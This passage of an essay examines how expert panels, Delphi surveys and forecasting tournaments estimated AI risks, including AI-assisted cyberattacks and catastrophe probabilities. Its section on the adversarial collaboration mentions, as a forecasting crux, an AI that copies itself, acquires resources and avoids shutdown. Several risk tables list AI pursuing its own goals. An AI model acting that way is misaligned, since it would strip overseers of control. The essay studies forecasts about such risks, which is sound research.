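The reef study shows more clearly where the improvement came from, because the researchers scored individuals and groups in both rounds. They randomly assigned participants to eight groups. Answers eventually became available for 13 of the 14 questions. The scores below measure the typical error on a logarithmic scale, adjusted for the spread of answers to each question. Lower scores are better.

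| Round | Median individual | Median group average |
|---|---|---|
| First, before discussion | 0.042 | 0.032 |
| Second, after discussion | 0.035 | 0.027 |

Averaging the first answers cut the error by about a quarter. Discussion and revision then cut the groups' error by roughly another 15%. The groups' 80% ranges contained the true value 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second.

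The defence study shows an even larger gain from averaging. Nine experts answered 14 questions whose answers the organisers knew. The typical expert's 90% ranges contained the truth only 36% of the time. Combining the first-round answers with equal weights produced ranges that contained it 93% of the time, although they were about twice as wide. In the second round, eight of the nine experts' own ranges improved, by a median of 18 percentage points, but the combined ranges stayed at 93%. Twenty experts had taken part in both rounds, but the researchers excluded 11 from the scoring because those experts had looked up or already knew some of the answers.

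A group can gain less from revision than its members do because their errors may already cancel out. If the truth is 40 and two experts answer 20 and 60, their average is exactly right. If the second expert improves her answer to 50, the average falls to 35. In the reef study, 67% of the median person's changes to their best guesses were improvements, compared with only 52% of changes to the median group's average.

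### Discussion, or just a second try?

None of these studies had a control group that answered twice without feedback or discussion, so the second answers might have improved because of the discussion, the graphs, or the extra time to think.

Repeating a question is probably not the main cause of the improvement. In the Leuven experiment, people's second guesses were worse on average than their first, and the 2026 reanalysis found that repetition barely changed a crowd's error. But those participants mostly answered general knowledge questions from memory. IDEA participants had days or weeks between rounds and could read anything, so some would have improved their forecasts without a group.

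Wintle and colleagues report that among people who revised their forecasts, second answers were 23% better than first ones. That figure leaves out everyone who kept their first answer, so it doesn't show how much the group average improved. In data from the tournament's last three years, Hanea and colleagues found that participants who commented more and shared or read more links had better Brier scores. The discussion may have helped them, or conscientious forecasters may have participated more.

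Participants also gave narrower ranges after the discussion. How active they had been had no detectable effect on this narrowing, and the researchers suspect that seeing other people's ranges made participants more confident. If so, the graphs may have affected participants' confidence while the discussion affected their accuracy.

To separate these effects, an organiser could assign groups at random to four versions of the second round. One would answer again immediately, another would answer after two weeks of private reading, a third would see the graph after those two weeks, and the last would see the graph and discuss it. The comparison should use the error of each group's average estimate, and it would need many groups because each yields only one result per question.

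In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright counted 12 studies in which Delphi groups beat the plain average of people who had not interacted, two in which they did worse and two ties. Some improvement is possible, then, without open discussion. Hanea and colleagues caution that later Delphi rounds often bring answers closer together without making them more accurate, and that experts seem to need one another's reasons as well as their numbers.

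Discussion may also lead people to make the same errors. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement*, which uses the tournament data, reports that this loss of independence was modest and that better group accuracy made up for it.

### How groups go wrong

People can converge without learning anything. Suppose the truth is 20 and five experts see a graph of their answers. Each moves halfway towards the group's average:

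| | Answers | Average | Mean squared error of the individuals | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10, 20, 30, 40, 100 | 40 | 1,400 | 400 |
| After | 25, 30, 35, 40, 70 | 40 | 650 | 400 |

The typical individual's error has more than halved, but the group's estimate is as wrong as before. Individual improvement in the second round is therefore weak evidence that the group learned anything. The narrower spread could also mislead readers into trusting the average more. Participants in the reef study showed little sign of converging like this. The typical person changed only three of 13 best guesses, and the researchers worried more about people sticking to their first answers.

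Dominant participants cause a different error, because they move the average itself. Suppose nine experts put a risk at 5% and a famous tenth expert puts it at 50%. The average is 9.5%. If four of the nine move to 30% after she speaks, the average rises to 19.5%. The change is an improvement if she brought new evidence, but a mistake if they deferred to her fame. Giving second answers privately reduces the pressure to defer, but the experts still remember who said what. The facilitators of the defence study thought meeting in person produced better arguments than email, but they also found strong personalities harder to manage in person.

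Organisers can check for deference by asking everyone who revises an answer to say why. A misread question, a new fact and an arithmetic error are good reasons. "The others were all lower" is a good reason only if the others knew something the reviser didn't.

Shared errors are the hardest to fix. In the reef study, the average estimate of all 58 people who finished was no more accurate than that of a typical group of five to nine, so the remaining error was probably mostly bias. Discussion reduces a shared bias only if someone mentions a fact that the others don't know. Before the discussion, the organiser can ask each expert to list the main evidence behind their first estimate. The facilitator can then open with the items that appear on only one list.

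## What group protocols have produced on AI risk

Since 2025, researchers have put questions about AI risk to two panels that followed the IDEA protocol and to a much larger Delphi panel. Nobody can yet score the answers against outcomes, so the evidence comes from how the estimates moved and the reasons experts gave. These sometimes show whether an expert corrected a misreading, learned something new or just moved towards the group.

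### A two-hour pilot on one step of an attack

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot by SaferAI, an AI risk management research organisation, that aimed to turn benchmark scores into probabilities of harm. The pilot used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises for testing AI systems. Most of the exercises have a record of how long the fastest human team took, and the researchers chose five with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

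For each exercise, experts assumed it was the hardest one a model could solve. They estimated the probability that a criminal group using that model would succeed at one technical step of an attack, given that the group had completed the earlier steps. The researchers told the experts that a group without AI would succeed 25% of the time, a figure from professional forecasters in another study.

The researchers split the experts into two groups, separating colleagues from the same organisation. Each exercise lasted 15 minutes: seven and a half for reading and a private estimate, five for discussion, and two and a half for a final estimate. IDEA organisers normally allow about two weeks for the private estimates alone.

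Seven experts answered every question, but the researchers dropped two for misreading what was asked. The published table still lists seven people because it includes two with estimates for only the first two exercises, presumably the two who had to leave after an hour. The averages below cover the other five, three in group A and two in group B. Each cell gives the average before and after discussion.

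| Exercise (fastest human time) | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (7 minutes) | 30.7% → 28.0% | 25.3% → 25.5% | 5.4 → 2.5 |
| 2 (42 minutes) | 44.0% → 41.7% | 28.5% → 27.5% | 15.5 → 14.2 |
| 3 (about 2 hours) | 40.0% → 39.0% | 30.0% → 30.0% | 10.0 → 9.0 |
| 4 (about 4 hours) | 51.7% → 58.3% | 33.5% → 33.0% | 18.2 → 25.3 |
| 5 (5.5 hours) | 70.0% → 71.7% | 37.5% → 38.0% | 32.5 → 33.7 |

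The clearest correction came on exercise 1, which all seven people in the published table answered. Their first estimates were 25%, 25.5%, 27%, 28%, 30%, 35% and 75%, with a mean of 35%. After the discussion, the expert who had said 75% switched to 30%, which accounts for 6.4 points of the mean's 7.4-point fall to 28%. The expert left no explanation, but Murray and colleagues report that some people interpreted the question differently, especially on the early exercises. A 45-point change after a five-minute discussion looks more like a corrected misreading than a new opinion about AI. As with the starfish counts on the reef, an organiser could have limited the outlier's effect by using the median, which was 28% before and after the discussion.

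On exercise 4, group A's estimates went from 40%, 55% and 60% to 55%, 60% and 60%, while both members of group B settled on 33%. The estimates within each group became closer, but the gap between the groups grew from 18 points to 25. The final mean of all five estimates was 48%, more than six points from any individual estimate.

The groups disagreed about what success on a benchmark implies. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a great deal. Group B reasoned that the benchmark's exercises are isolated puzzles, while a real operation involves many connected problems. It also reasoned that few criminals know how to use a model well.

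These arguments are partly about different things, since group A's depends on who the attacker is and group B's on how well test results carry over to real work. An organiser could ask about the second issue directly. Suppose both groups agreed that the attacker would succeed 80% of the time if the model removed every technical obstacle. If t is the share of that improvement that a model at the level of exercise 5 delivers in practice, then:

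estimate = 25% + t × (80% − 25%)

Group A's final average implies that t is 85%, and group B's implies 24%. Murray and colleagues think building more exercises of the same kind won't help. They recommend uplift studies, which compare people working with and without a model and could measure something close to t.

Discussion may not have caused the split. Before the experts had discussed any exercise, everyone in group A except the expert who said 75% gave a higher estimate on exercise 1 than anyone in group B. Chance can easily produce such a difference between two small groups. Discussion probably helped preserve it, because by exercise 4 each group had talked through three exercises and its members' first estimates were no longer independent. On exercise 5, a group B expert wrote that the discussion had suggested caring less about "is this a hard task" and more about whether the exercise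 resembled a real network. Experts discussed the exercises only within their own group, so neither group had to answer the other's argument.

Experts also asked the organisers to define several things:

- how well the target defends itself
- how good the average criminal group is at using language models
- how long the group has to complete the step
- whether the model solves the exercise once or consistently
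- whether it succeeds at the first attempt or needs several
- whether the exercise is typical of others that take people equally long

Any of these could change an answer substantially. A model that solves an exercise on 30% of its attempts has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, so two experts could disagree about whether it can solve the exercise. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimates with each exercise, because the exercises came in order of difficulty.

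### Nine experts on ransomware

SaferAI's next panel had weeks to work instead of minutes. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated the risk of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, a risk the researchers had split into ten factors. Six were probabilities that an attack succeeds at a given step. The other four were the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the ransom and the cost of recovery.

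The experts answered the four-part question about 50 times in all, once for each factor at each of five levels of AI capability. Superforecasters led the online discussion between the two rounds.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew with the AI's capability, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed roughly constant. Part of the difference arises because a probability can't exceed 100%. If a step succeeds 60% of the time without AI, AI can't double that rate, but one expert can expect twice as many attackers and another twenty times as many. Comparing odds would remove this ceiling. A rise from 60% to 90% increases the probability by half but multiplies the odds by six, from 1.5 to 9.

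The quantities also depend on how criminals behave, which a benchmark doesn't measure. In the discussion, some experts argued that AI would automate the most time-consuming work, so each criminal group could attack more companies. Others doubted that the groups would want to, because more attacks attract more attention.

Experts also noticed that a few groups carry out most attacks, which makes "the average attacker" ambiguous. Suppose two strong groups carry out 80% of attacks and succeed 40% of the time, while eight weak groups carry out the rest and succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate is 16% per group but 34% per attack. If AI doubles the weak groups' success rate, the average rises to 24% per group but only to 36% per attack. Two experts who agree about AI's effects could therefore report very different amounts of uplift if they use different averages.

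One of the probabilities the experts disagreed about most was the chance that the victim pays. They had to infer it from a model's success at hacking exercises, and many found that hard. Some pointed out that skills tended to improve together in earlier models, so a model that was good at programming was also good at negotiating, but that newer training methods had weakened the link. Discussion can spread facts like this, since a ransomware specialist might not know how developers train their models.

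Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's mean. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has some reason to doubt it. For each expert, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the mean. Suppose an expert's ranges on five questions are 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 points wide. If her best guesses are 4, 2, 9, 7 and 15 points from the mean, in the same order, the correlation is 0.8. If they are 7, 2, 15, 9 and 4 points from it, the correlation is 0.1.

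The nine experts' scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. A low score suggests that an expert gives ranges of similar width whether or not others agree with her. It doesn't show that she is overconfident, because she may know something the others don't, and the whole group may be wrong. Scale can also raise the scores. Questions about dollars produce wider ranges and larger distances than questions about percentages, so pooling the two kinds of question would make width and distance appear related.

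Two sets of answers suggest that some experts didn't use all the information they had. One expert's estimate was a third of the baseline in the briefing, which, read literally, means that AI would cut that factor by two-thirds. Murray and colleagues suspect that the expert ignored the baseline, but the expert may have thought it was too high. For example, if the briefing says 300, and an expert answers 100 with AI but believes the true figure without AI is 80, she expects an increase of 25%. Asking experts for their own baseline would show whether they ignored the one in the briefing or disagreed with it. Another expert gave the same estimate for one factor at all five levels of AI capability, which could be a considered view or a sign of fatigue after dozens of similar questions.

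In each run of their Monte Carlo simulation, the researchers drew one expert at random and took the values for all ten factors from that expert's distributions. This kept each of the nine experts' views intact, including the extreme ones, whereas IDEA usually averages the answers to each question. The mean increase in risk was larger than the increase in at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes, so a small share of very high outcomes strongly affected it.

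Murray and colleagues don't compare the experts' first- and second-round answers in their findings, so they don't show how far the answers converged. Their summary of the discussion contains many arguments and facts that some experts probably hadn't considered, but few clear corrections of misreadings. Nobody is likely to find out whether the second answers were more accurate, even though the conditions the estimates assumed are being met. By late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the Cybench exercises it tried, and stronger models have followed. But attackers publish little about their operations, and what they reveal is mostly about successful attacks, so nobody can observe the success rates that the experts estimated.

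### Three written rounds on 24 risks

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) helped lead, had no live discussion. It covered a far wider range of risks, including discrimination, fraud, environmental harm and AI systems pursuing their own goals. The 272 experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

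For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm by 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The experts did this twice, first assuming no new precautions against AI risks and then assuming "pragmatic" precautions, meaning cost-effective efforts by companies and governments. If an expert gave the five levels 5, 15, 40, 25 and 15 points, her probability of catastrophe was 15% and her average severity, counting the levels from 1 to 5, was 3.3.

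The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Between rounds, the organisers circulated histograms of the answers, anonymous comments and summaries of the comments.

The main results for four of the highest-rated risks are below. The intervals come from resampling the experts.

| Risk | Mean probability of catastrophe, no new precautions | 95% interval | With pragmatic precautions |
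|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks had an estimated probability of at least 10%, and all 24 were still above 5% with new precautions. The ranking of the five most severe risks means little because their average severities were all between 3.44 and 3.49.

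The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be calculated from the 18 probabilities alone, because it depends on how much the outcomes overlap, which the study didn't measure. If each outcome had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would range from 10%, if they all described the same event, to 85%, if they were independent. The overlap is probably large, since an AI that helps to make a weapon fits under both of the first two risks in the table.

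The effect of precautions is also hard to interpret. The organisers kept their description of the precautions short to avoid steering people, so each expert imagined a different set of policies. One expert wondered how much of the usual 5-to-10-point reduction came from a habit of choosing round numbers.

Saeri and colleagues report the experts' final judgments but not how far those judgments moved between rounds. Other researchers could calculate this from the published data, but they would need to interpret the result with care. To save time, the organisers pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, so an unchanged answer could come from someone who had weighed the feedback or from someone who had skipped the page.

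The experts' comments show that some changed their minds. One updated their scores on competition after reading other people's comments and deciding that companies cutting corners on safety could cause severe harm. Another raised their rating of how responsible regulators are for preventing biased AI. Others kept their answers and explained why. One argued that regulators are responsible for AI risks only in the way that judges are responsible for crimes, because their job is to make others act. The survey's definition of responsibility combined the duty to act, the ability to act and a causal role in the harm, so people who agreed on all the facts could still give different ratings.

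### What "catastrophic" meant

Besides the thresholds of 1 million deaths and $100 billion in losses, the scale defined a catastrophe for eight other kinds of harm. For loss of privacy, for example, a state of total surveillance counted as a catastrophe. The experts' written comments show that they applied these definitions differently.

Comments on several risks treat $100 billion over five years as $20 billion a year. According to one comment, AI-assisted scams already exceed that rate, which makes a catastrophe by 2030 close to certain. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI also passed $20 billion in 2025. On this reading, they would add up to a catastrophe in five years if AI played a part in all of them. Someone who pictures a single disaster would give a far lower probability.

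Experts also differed on what counts as a loss from AI. One pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, the loss would total $100 billion, even if society as a whole were flourishing. Another asked whether to measure harm in absolute terms or against a world without AI. A third put the chance of catastrophe from governance failures at 40% because such failures cause other harms, some of which had their own survey questions.

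The scale also left a gap between severe losses, which ended at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which began at $100 billion. One expert asked which box to tick for losses in between. The organisers had tested the survey on six experts, who thought aloud as they filled it in, and found that some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. They therefore raised the threshold for a catastrophe to $100 billion, but left the severe category unchanged.

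These differences matter more because the study reports means. Suppose 15% of experts count accumulated losses and give a probability of 90%, while the rest picture a single disaster and give 5%. The mean is 18%, about the same as the study's figure for centralisation of power, although nobody gave an answer near it. Resampling the experts would produce an interval around 18% that reflects who took part but not the two readings of the question. The published averages don't show how common each reading was.

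The written rounds exposed some of these problems. One expert quoted the organisers' summary, which said that earlier comments raised basic questions about how to judge harm, and concluded that the survey was vague on this point. But experts who only exchange anonymous comments can't ask one another which meaning they had in mind, and each can keep a different one through every round. After the first round, a facilitator could have sorted the comments by meaning and split the question into one about accumulated losses and one about a single disaster. Experts would then have had to answer both from scratch, because an answer to the original question could have been about either.

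## Tournaments and standing panels on AI risk

Experts in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study could exchange only anonymous comments, and nobody can score their answers yet. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gave participants far more time to argue and paid them to persuade one another. Its organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute also mixed questions about 2100 with questions that would resolve within three years, to compare participants' long-run opinions with their short-run accuracy.

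### Four months of argument

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other subjects. It had four stages. Participants first answered alone and wrote down their reasons. They then discussed the questions in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, superforecasters and experts worked in mixed teams, and in the fourth, each team read another team's arguments. The organisers gave prizes for good written reasons. For questions about the distant future, they rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

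The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
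| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probabilities of an AI catastrophe and of extinction from AI by 2100 were six to eight times as high as the superforecasters'. The groups were closer on how often a catastrophe would end in extinction. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. They disagreed mainly about how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe.

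Some of the teams' arguments for low estimates apply only to extinction. The teams pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. That is a reason to doubt that everyone would die, but it doesn't bear on whether people would keep control of their future, which these questions didn't cover.

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. The median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the 78 superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among just over 20 experts. The gap shrank from ninefold to sixfold, so different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of it. If the superforecasters' two medians are consistent with each other, they gave AGI by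 2070 at most a 22.5% chance (0.225/1).

The two groups disagreed less about priorities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks, both gave AI the largest share.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, warned in an interview that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so the tournament's figures could be too high or too low (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

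### Why so few minds changed

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group changed the other's views much. The researchers suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views because they faced little risk of embarrassing feedback on questions about the distant future. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried the others were.

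The first of these observations has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it far exceeds human ability, and who doesn't expect that before 2030, would also give ordinary short-run forecasts and extreme long-run ones. The second is harder to explain away because participants had months to read one another's estimates.

Participants had more mundane explanations. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details by then. This participant said that most notes looked hastily written and that a team consisted of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and thought teams of three to five would have worked better. Another had wanted calls instead of comment threads. Elsewhere, participants recalled careless answers, such as a higher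 probability that something would happen by 2030 than by 2050.

The results also depended on who took part. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a threat to humanity. A commenter on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the experts who stayed were those most worried about extinction, the expert medians are too high for the field as a whole. The experts who stayed may also have been the least likely to change their minds.

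The institute also found that people who gave high estimates for AI risk tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Some of the disagreement about AI therefore seems to come from different views of how fragile the world is, which arguments about AI alone would not change.

### The first 38 outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts on these questions with the outcomes. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the outcome that occurred. The first three rows are benchmarks that test AI systems on competition mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts.

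| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' forecasts would have given them a joint probability about 65 times as high as the superforecasters' did. But the outcomes aren't independent, because they have a common cause in language models improving faster than people expected. If they amount to one surprise, the ratio is only between 2 and 4. By Bayes' theorem, someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right about the pace of AI would then raise the experts' chance of being right from 50% to between 67% and 80%.

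The experts' advantage disappeared on other subjects. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

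Both groups did much better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly, and the rules are hard to beat on those. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

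The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero. That doesn't show that skill and risk estimates are unrelated, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Random error in a measure shrinks its correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

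Reliability here means the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real skill. If reliability is 0.3 and the true correlation is 0.2, the observed correlation would be about 0.11. With 169 people, chance often produces correlations of up to 0.15, so 0.11 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

More questions will resolve in 2030. One asks whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The wording lets anybody check the outcome even though people define AGI in different ways, but forecasters have to predict Bostrom's opinions as well as the progress of AI.

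### Eight weeks between sceptics and worried experts

The participants' complaints were a reason to try again with fewer people and a single topic. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who thought AI very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were worried about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the worried participants were domain experts. The institute published the results in 2024.

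Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. They also looked for "cruxes", questions resolving soon whose answers would change somebody's mind. The medians were:

| | Sceptics | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
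| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap between the first two estimates fell by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. The change looks smaller in odds. The worried group's odds were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and 208 times at the end, which closed only 8% of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard. No comparison group answered twice without arguing, so the institute can't tell how much of the five-point fall was noise.

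The project weakens the idea that the 2022 tournament failed only because people didn't engage. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, and the participants put in between 25 and 100 hours. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he had seen no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. Still, the institute had chosen these people because they disagreed strongly, and people with settled views are probably less likely to change their minds than members of a typical panel.

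The rest of the table shows that both groups expected powerful AI, which the institute defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group reasoned that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones.

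The two groups nearly agreed about severe harm over 1,000 years. That question covered a longer period than the one about 2100 and more outcomes, including large falls in population and very low wellbeing. The institute's results don't show how much of the agreement came from the later date and how much from the broader definition. A policymaker who saw only the answers for 2100 would think one group considered AI dangerous and the other considered it safe.

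Events before 2030 seemed unlikely to settle the argument. One of the groups' best cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The groups expected this crux to close about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between them. The sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance. It would lead them to raise their estimate of existential risk tenfold, to 1%, still far below the worried group's estimate.

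### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A tournament records what people thought on one occasion. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to survey the same people about once a month for three years. According to the institute, the panel began with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

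*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that repeated surveys of this kind may help to separate real changes of mind from noise. The panel's first repeated question, on how AI will affect society by 2040, came in its eighth wave in spring 2026, almost a year after people first answered it. AI changed so much in that time that one repetition can't separate the two. In the same wave, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

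The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about risk. It used the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe. Experts estimated the chance of one caused by AI in two different worlds. In the first, progress is slow and AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the second, progress is rapid and AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians:

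| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts' estimates without a scenario, 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, allow a rough consistency check. If the two scenarios above were the only possibilities, the 2030 estimate would imply a 24% chance of rapid progress and the 2050 estimate a 25% chance. The panel also uses a "moderate" scenario, and medians don't have to obey the rules of probability, but the answers are at least consistent with each other.

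A world with rapid AI progress may differ in other ways, such as weaker regulation or fiercer competition between states, and the experts' answers include the effects of those differences. The fivefold difference by 2050 and 2100 therefore doesn't mean that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth.

In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. In 2026, the panel's experts gave 2%, although AI had advanced faster than most people expected. This drop can't show that experts have become less worried, because the two groups contain different people and the institute had recruited many of the 2022 experts through organisations that work on threats to humanity.

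The superforecasters weren't always more sceptical than the experts. Their median probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it occurs, will come by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 31% chance of one by 2035, so this forecast will be tested much sooner than the ones about catastrophe.

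Some of the questions still allowed two readings. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. Forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated war and disease as separate risks. The two groups could expect the same disasters and disagree only about which ones to attribute to AI.

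Another question was when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute did not count this because Anthropic had already released the models. A panellist who took the question to cover any government block on a powerful model would have counted it.

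The forecasts of cybercrime losses in 2031 are easier to check. The median forecast is $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Reported losses have grown by about 27% a year since 2022, when they were $10.3 billion. If they keep growing at that rate, they will reach about $87 billion in 2031, well above the forecast for rapid progress. If they grow by the same number of dollars each year, they will reach about $42 billion, slightly below the forecast for slow progress. The tournament's participants couldn't beat trend extrapolation, so organisers should show panellists both trends and ask those who depart from them to explain why.

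### Scoring the panel in 2026

The panel's early forecasts about AI capabilities have already aged badly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several of them, including his own as a member of the panel:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd, higher than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
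| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd, well above the average: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people need | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

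Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, while experts had underestimated it less. The superforecasters also did worse than the experts on AI questions in the 2022 tournament. The questions Todd chose lean towards capabilities and revenue. He notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

He attributes part of his error to thinking in percentage points. On a benchmark, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of solving a problem. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and then adds two points a year will forecast far too little progress. An organiser could show forecasters past scores on the log-odds scale before asking for an estimate.

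Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions that each carry a million-dollar reward, until about 2054. In the panel's first report, Murphy and colleagues write that the experts gave AI a 60% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If the solution holds up, the panel's 60% forecast gets a fairly good Brier score of 0.16, although the event came 14 years before the deadline. A yes-or-no question with a distant date doesn't penalize forecasters for being wrong about the timing, so it helps to ask for forecasts at several dates.

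The experts have been underestimating the speed of AI progress, and they said that rapid progress would make an AI catastrophe several times more likely. If they now give the rapid scenario more weight, their overall risk estimates should rise, even if they don't change their minds about how dangerous each scenario is.

### A threshold that models had already crossed

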